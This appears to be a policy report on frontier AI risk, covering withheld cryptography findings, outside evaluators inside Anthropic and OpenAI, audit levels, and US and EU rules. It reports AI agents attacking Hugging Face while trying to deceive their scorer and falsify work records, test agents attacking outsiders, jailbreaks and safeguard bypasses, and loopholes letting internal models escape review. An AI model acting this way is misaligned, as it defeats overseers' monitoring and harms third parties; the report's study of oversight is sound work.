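The gap may be short. By July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was approaching the leading American models in independent tests and beating them in some, according to a CNBC report summarised by the Greek news site Reporter. These were general tests, so they do not show that Kimi K3 matched Mythos at cyberattacks. A developer can also weaken a model's hacking ability before publishing it. Moonshot later did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but much of the ability remained in the company's own tests.

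Z.ai released GLM-5.2 openly, so it cannot take the model back from criminals, who can use it to read stolen data as readily as Hugging Face used it to read an attack log. For the same reason, no company or government could have cut Hugging Face off in the middle of its investigation. Whether open release is justified depends on the model. The benefits to defenders may well outweigh the harms if a model mainly speeds up analysis, but openly releasing one that can break into most of the world's unpatched software would be very hard to justify before that software is repaired.

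Hugging Face also got what it needed from a model that was already public. Its case is good evidence for verifying defenders faster and keeping capable open models available, but weak evidence for publishing the parameters of a model like Mythos.

Supporters of broad access are right that many people need help. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A programme with about 200 members reaches at most one in a thousand of them. Developers cannot vet the rest by hand in a few months, so they will have to rely on quicker checks and on classifiers, both of which make more mistakes.

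### Withholding a finding instead of a model

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, published on OpenAI's website, the companies withheld the methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

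They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the discovery was new and valid, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

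Secrecy makes more sense here than for an ordinary software flaw, which the maker can often patch in weeks. When the mathematics behind an algorithm is weak, everyone who uses it has to switch to another. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several more years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods immediately would have given attackers a long time to use them.

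Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July and published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). No working system was at risk. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day, so publication may have kept a weak algorithm out of use. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing its new algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a good argument for publishing attacks on candidate algorithms, though a weaker one when people already depend on the algorithm.

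The secret will last only if nobody else makes the same discovery or steals it. It is unclear from the statement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, but both found some within months, which suggests that a third developer could too. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Google had also told the government of faster progress than expected in this kind of mathematics, though to a lesser extent.

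Theft may be the more urgent danger. US intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that both companies' security was at or just below level three on a five-level scale devised by the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. A written description of a mathematical method is also much smaller than a model's parameters, which makes it easier to steal.

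The NSA had asked the companies to pause this research, and VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did. The news agency AFP took the companies' joint statement to mean that the tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). In the statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies are right that defenders would have had less reason to hurry if nobody had looked for weaknesses. But more research also gives companies more secrets, which they may be unable to protect.

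Announcing the weaknesses without the methods gave organisations a reason to replace their algorithms sooner, but it also told rivals that there were weaknesses to find. The companies are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards cannot stop someone who uses another developer's model, so the outcome depends mainly on how quickly organisations replace the old algorithms.

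## Can outside evaluators check the developers?

Most of what the public knows about a developer's safeguards comes from the developer. Outside evaluators can check some of it, and by late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving them more access than before. Anthropic thinks such evaluators need four things, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026):

- the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims
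- financial and operational independence from the company
- access to information about how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work, as well as to the model itself
- freedom to publish.

Evaluators also need enough time, and somebody has to be obliged to act on what they find.

### Testing, auditing and investigating

Testing a model requires the least access. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, which compared it with other recent OpenAI models (*Scheming research*). OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for long-range autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Such tests show how a model behaves under test conditions, but not whether the company's monitors would catch the same behaviour in everyday use.

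To audit a company's claim, outside evaluators need access to the evidence behind it. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted report, got written answers from Anthropic and interviewed staff. It judged that Anthropic was, on balance, justified in keeping the redacted passages secret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that an earlier review used a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

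Investigating an incident requires records of what happened and the time to read them. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study the attack on Hugging Face, and focused mostly on one week in July, although agents had first reached the internet in May. OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the attack, so the team could not question it. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

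### METR's team inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. People in this role are called embedded assessors or embedded evaluators.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work with its rivals. The team keeps its work secret even from METR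 colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Most evaluators will have fewer rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, while those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

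### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run. A broader study of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
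- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models to help monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This is less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed. None of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This rule is most likely to deter an employee who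 wants to report something the company would rather keep quiet.

Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

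OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The terms still improve on testing only a finished model, because assessors will see training records and intermediate versions. But Zvi points out that none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had followed those rules.

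### Access, independence, payment and publication

The UK AI Security Institute provides another kind of outside check. It is a government body, but developers submit to its tests voluntarily. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar agreements with the institute and with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
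|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams, except for customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, records and staff, within an agreed scope | Models and safeguards that companies agree to share |
| Independence | Non-profit chosen by Anthropic | Outside organisations chosen by OpenAI | Part of the British government; cannot compel companies to take part |
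| Payment | METR uses its own funds | METR takes no fee; OpenAI supplies computing for Apollo's and Transluce's tests | Public money |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | The institute publishes findings itself |

Anthropic pays another evaluator directly. Accenture, a consulting company, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

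### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels depend on how much auditors can see for themselves and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level | Evidence | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
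| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Wide coverage of the company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of models and safeguards fit AAL-1. They can show that a safeguard fails, but they reveal little about how the company makes decisions.

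OpenAI's arrangements lie between the first two levels. Apollo and METR will see the kind of non-public evidence that AAL-2 calls for, but each assessor studies only part of the company's work, and OpenAI controls much of what they can see. The four studies will amount to an audit of the whole company only if somebody combines them and fills the gaps.

METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, because it can examine the company's practices and talk to staff without asking for each document. Whether it reaches that level depends on how it uses that access. Neither company's arrangement could rule out deception, since an evaluator might never learn that a record was missing.

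An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so they want continuous monitoring as well as periodic reviews. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would benefit if companies bought or accepted more audits. Their scale is fairly demanding of auditors, though, since it rates the best practice of the time at the lowest level.

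### What outside findings have changed

Outside evaluators have most clearly improved safeguards when they found a specific fault. In July 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way around those protections that worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the systems the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws, but the product was already public when CAISI tested it.

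Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had "materially improved the security of our systems". Companies have a reason to call these partnerships useful, but when they do, they also admit that outsiders found weaknesses they had missed.

METR's staff have looked for similar weaknesses in internal monitoring. METR lists a three-week test of Anthropic's systems, published in March 2026, and another of OpenAI's, published in October with help from Redwood Research. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. A company can usually fix such faults without delaying a product, so it has little reason to resist the tests.

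METR has also challenged a company's reasoning. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Such a finding can improve the argument for a model's safety without changing the model or its safeguards.

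Outside findings have had less visible influence on releases. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns* also attributes the decision to internal testing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 even though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of it, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the institute had found that it was much better at controlling its written reasoning. Neither finding proved that a release would be unsafe, but the companies alone decided how much weight to give them.

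#### METR's report on the pace of research

A METR report published on 5 November tested whether a company would act on a finding about its own threshold. From 12 August to 29 October, in work separate from the embedded team, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though with much uncertainty (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

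METR calculated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read her colleagues' report and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Zvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

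The evidence is inconclusive. METR warned that its measure might exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and promised new safety measures and the company's own analysis of where it stood against the policy (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR's work therefore put pressure on Anthropic to respond but did not oblige the company to accept Cotra's reading or to slow down.

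### Dependence on the companies' goodwill

Companies choose their evaluators, negotiate what the evaluators may see, and can decline to invite them back. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

Employees may also fear talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that month, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right about the violations, assessors who rely on interviews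 will learn less if staff are afraid to talk.

Payment can make evaluators even more dependent on developers. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They add that an evaluator may own shares in a company or hope to work there.

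METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest by relying on donations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But the companies still give it access to their models and let it use them for free. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In September, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators. They wanted evaluators not to be owned or governed by frontier developers, not to have other significant business with them, and not to receive any reward that depends on what they find. Paying Accenture directly for its work does not necessarily break these conditions, but it gives Accenture more to lose than METR if the relationship ends.

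METR's findings suggest that depending on developers for access has not stopped it from criticising them. It criticised Anthropic's risk report, and it published evidence of accelerating research while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Readers can't tell, though, whether METR softened other criticisms to keep its access.

Redaction is a more immediate problem. Anthropic removed from the November report most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up too. That is a serious reason, and companies also have grounds to worry about leaks from evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026,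 including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information. An expert unconnected to METR or Anthropic could be allowed to read the full evidence and check the conclusions without making the details public.

### Weak standards

Even an independent evaluator with full access can get misleading results from a poor test. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the UK AI Security Institute objected in July 2025 that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and often led researchers to exaggerate. Defenders replied that extreme scenarios help reveal what a model might do. But when researchers have closed off every alternative to misbehaving, they learn little about how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Independent evaluators can also run tests unsafely, as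 the institute did in July 2026, when agents in one of its own tests attacked outsiders.

The rules an auditor applies can be weak too, as Gallagher said of Anthropic's compliance framework. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a company's conduct with regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies. Auditors would also choose their own measures. A separate body would accredit them and could withdraw accreditation for poor work.

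An audit against a company's own policy is still useful when the policy makes specific promises. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects its evaluators to verify whether it keeps its safety commitments. For instance, they could compare the dates of tests with the dates staff got access to a model, which outsiders cannot do. If OpenAI gave an assessor the same task, disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would be easier to resolve.

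### How quickly access has widened

Supporters of the current approach can point to how fast it has changed. In October 2025, METR published its review of a single Anthropic report. Four companies took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report in spring 2026, and by that October METR had a team inside Anthropic. Koivula and Tlaie give a historical reason for optimism. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products from vehicles to medical devices.

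However, the developers made these recent changes under unusual pressure. Amodei and Altman made their promises after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and in late September their companies and four others, including Google and Meta, joined a voluntary White House accord on outside evaluation (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*). OpenAI's narrower terms in November suggest that companies can reduce access again once they work out the details. Short contracts make this easier because OpenAI can offer less in the next one without formally breaking an agreement.

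Giving evaluators wider access also does not oblige a developer to act on what they find. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas Anthropic decides whether to follow any warning METR publishes.

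## What can governments require or stop?

The European Union comes closest to having a bank regulator's powers over AI developers. California can fine a company for breaking safety rules, but the company writes most of those rules itself. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, but a Commerce Department order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers.

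### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- publish a report with each new model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played
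- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about the risks or about their own compliance.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

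The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside testing, protection against theft and the risks of internal use. The law sets no threshold and requires no particular safeguard. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore meet its legal duty with a compliance framework much thinner than its voluntary policy.

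The duty to comply still has some force. A company accused of making a false statement about its compliance can defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but this defence does not cover failing to follow the framework itself. OpenAI's argument that its rule on GPT-5.3-Codex was "ambiguous" would therefore help it less against a claim by California that it broke the rule than against a claim that it misled the public.

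The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Legislators cut this maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For the smallest company subject to all the law's duties, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Legislators also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

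Kwon and Casper point out that nobody independently verifies what companies report under SB 53. The law also gives no official the power to block a release.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical to SB 53, but developers will have only 72 hours to report most critical incidents. They must also register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in the Act.

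The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet the Act's requirements. Companies that sign it and develop the most capable models agree to write a safety framework, assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents. They must also give regulators a detailed report on each model they put on the market. As in California, they define their own levels of risk and decide which risks are acceptable.

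The EU has much stronger enforcement powers. Under Article 101 of the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that does not comply. Under the Act, these powers begin in August 2026. The Act does not require developers to get approval before release, so the Commission would normally act on a model that people were already using.

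| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No, starts in January 2027 | Yes |
| Models used only internally | Confidential summaries of risk assessments | Confidential summaries of risk assessments | Probably covered if used in the EU, but untested |
| Who verifies compliance | No independent verifier; the Attorney General enforces | No independent verifier; developers must register | The Commission can request documents and evaluate models |
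| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, going further than California on verification, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Connecticut has passed a narrower law that covers internal reporting of risks and protects whistleblowers.

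### Did the summer's break-ins count as incidents?

The Hugging Face break-in may not have been a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. The law recognises four kinds of incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the breach of Australia's Medicare portal is known to have caused such harm.

The fourth kind fits better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the software that scored them and to falsify records of their work. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking rather than deception, so a prosecutor could argue the exclusion did not apply. OpenAI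 could reply that the attempts never altered the logs its monitors read, and that nothing about them suggested a catastrophe.

Other definitions would have covered the attack more clearly. The Code of Practice requires developers to report "serious cybersecurity breaches", even if they have never released the model. In the United States, the definition in a June 2026 draft federal bill did not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, though it left out deception of the developer.

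It is unclear whether any regulator has used these laws in response to the summer's incidents, and one could be investigating without the public knowing. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating even the earlier complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### How an internal model could escape the rules

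Kwon and Casper studied how 2025 laws and bills treat models that companies use only internally. They found weaknesses in what the rules cover, when companies must reassess a model, and what regulators can find out.

Coverage often depends on undefined terms. Developers in California and New York must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. A company could give a powerful agent to the ten people who maintain its training code, decide that this was not extensive use, and skip the review. Under SB 53, a well-funded company that used its models only internally and sold nothing could also avoid coverage by staying below the $500 million revenue threshold, however capable those models were. New York's Act would not apply to a model that its developer built and ran entirely outside the state.

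In the EU, regulation of a model that stays inside a company depends on whether the model has been "placed on the market". Kwon and Casper think most such models would meet this test, because the AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use and treats a model built into such a system as being on the market. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. A company might claim this exemption for an agent that speeds up its AI research, although Kwon and Casper argue that work on commercial products should not qualify.

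The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2025, would have required developers to give the government code and model parameters on request, and banned them from deploying a model without complying. But the bill defined deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer could have ignored the requests and used the model internally for years without breaking the deployment ban.

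The rules on reassessment are written as though models change in distinct steps. Under the Code of Practice, a company must reassess a model if it has reason to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. But an agent might start by summarising documents, then get access to the company's code, permission to edit it, and finally the ability to launch training runs. The company could judge each change too small to require reassessment, even though together they would let the agent alter the next model. California's quarterly summaries might show the combined change, but only after the fact and only as the company chose to describe it.

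Regulators also can't ask about a model unless they know it exists. For an internal model, the EU mainly receives the company's general framework, because the detailed report is due only when the model goes on the market. New York's register will list developers but not their internal systems. An unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack could therefore be in use for months before a regulator knew enough to ask for its test results. Incident reports and whistleblowers may reveal such a model, but usually after something has gone wrong.

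Better drafting could close some of these gaps, for example by defining extensive use as a number of users or a share of computing power. The boundary between development and use is harder to define, because when an agent writes training code, the company is using one model while developing another.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that the federal government could stop a model quickly without a law on AI safety. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June, the department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly separate its American users from the rest. The controls ended on 30 June.

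The government never published the order. Most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from Anthropic, which called it an "export controls directive" based on national security. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about reported ways of getting around the models' safeguards. The company objected that these weaknesses were minor and that other developers' models had them too.

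The government did not disclose the order's legal basis either. Just Security thought it was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately send a company a letter saying it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It had apparently never used one so broadly, since the order applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States, and the models had not been under export controls before.

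If that was the legal basis, the law probably did not fit the problem. A weakness in a chatbot's safeguards might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, but outsiders cannot tell whether the government had evidence of this. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The order led to a general shutdown only because Anthropic went further than the order required.

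Anthropic's complaint of unequal treatment also deserves weight. Anthropic thinks no developer can rule out jailbreaks completely. If that is right, a rule that any jailbreak justifies suspension would apply to every public model. Just Security could not explain why the department had acted against only one company. It noted speculation that the order was part of a wider dispute, since the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. The government may have had a good reason that it could not reveal, but no one could test that reason in public.

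The order did give officials time to examine the models while few people could use them. With a settled procedure, officials could have had that time and also told Anthropic what evidence was needed, who would judge it and how to appeal. They could also have told other developers which weaknesses to fix. Customers who had built the models into their work got no warning and no date for regaining access. Just Security concluded that, without wider safety rules, the department might have no alternative to private orders of this kind.

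### Three bills in Congress

Three bills, none of which is law, would replace such orders with a procedure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 4 December 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
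| Approval before release | Not required | Required for advanced models | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Republican sponsor | None on the revised version | None | One |

#### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the approval system for medicines. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

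The FRONTIER Act would leave the decision with developers unless something has gone badly wrong. The version introduced in July would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California does, so a regulator would have struggled to show that the warnings at OpenAI in May and June met that test.

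The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the July bill for letting developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the bill with Trahan, argued that tying its duties to large investments in AI would spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that the annual audit and published framework would apply only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI over three years. The spending requirement takes account of what a company puts into development, which a test based on revenue alone would not, but a company that sold nothing would still be exempt from these duties.

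#### Evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release, so it is the best match for the gaps that Kwon and Casper found. A regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research.

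Testing before internal use would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the attack happened during a test. Government testers can make similar mistakes, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July. Evaluators inside a company would need authority over how the company sets up its tests, and someone would have to check how the evaluators set up their own.

#### Liability

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues describe no similar rule in the other two bills. Depending on the final wording, Hugging Face could then seek compensation from OpenAI without proving that OpenAI had broken a particular safety standard. The threat of such claims would give developers a reason to take precautions that no regulator had thought of.

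Liability works only after harm has occurred and the victim knows who caused it. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into didn't notice until Anthropic told them. A company that expected to be sued might be slower to search its old records, so liability needs to be paired with a duty to report incidents. Liability would also be a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that cost more than the company could pay.

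#### Definitions and state laws

The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover attacks like the one that inspired it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test and mostly involved an unreleased model.

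The bills' sponsors have also argued over whether a federal law should override state ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports, so companies would have had one set of rules instead of fifty. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the states would lose their powers immediately, while the federal system of audits would take years to build. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called an earlier draft from the same sponsors the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping limits on state laws made it harmful overall. Trahan's revision in November would keep stronger state laws, as would the other two bills.

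### Can lawmakers write good standards yet?

Supporters of binding standards point out that companies currently write and judge their own rules. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The White House accord of September relied mainly on voluntary measures, including internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since set a 31 December deadline for developers to hire outside auditors. Voluntary measures work least well on companies that do not want to take part. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited social media as an industry that Congress had left to regulate itself, with bad results.

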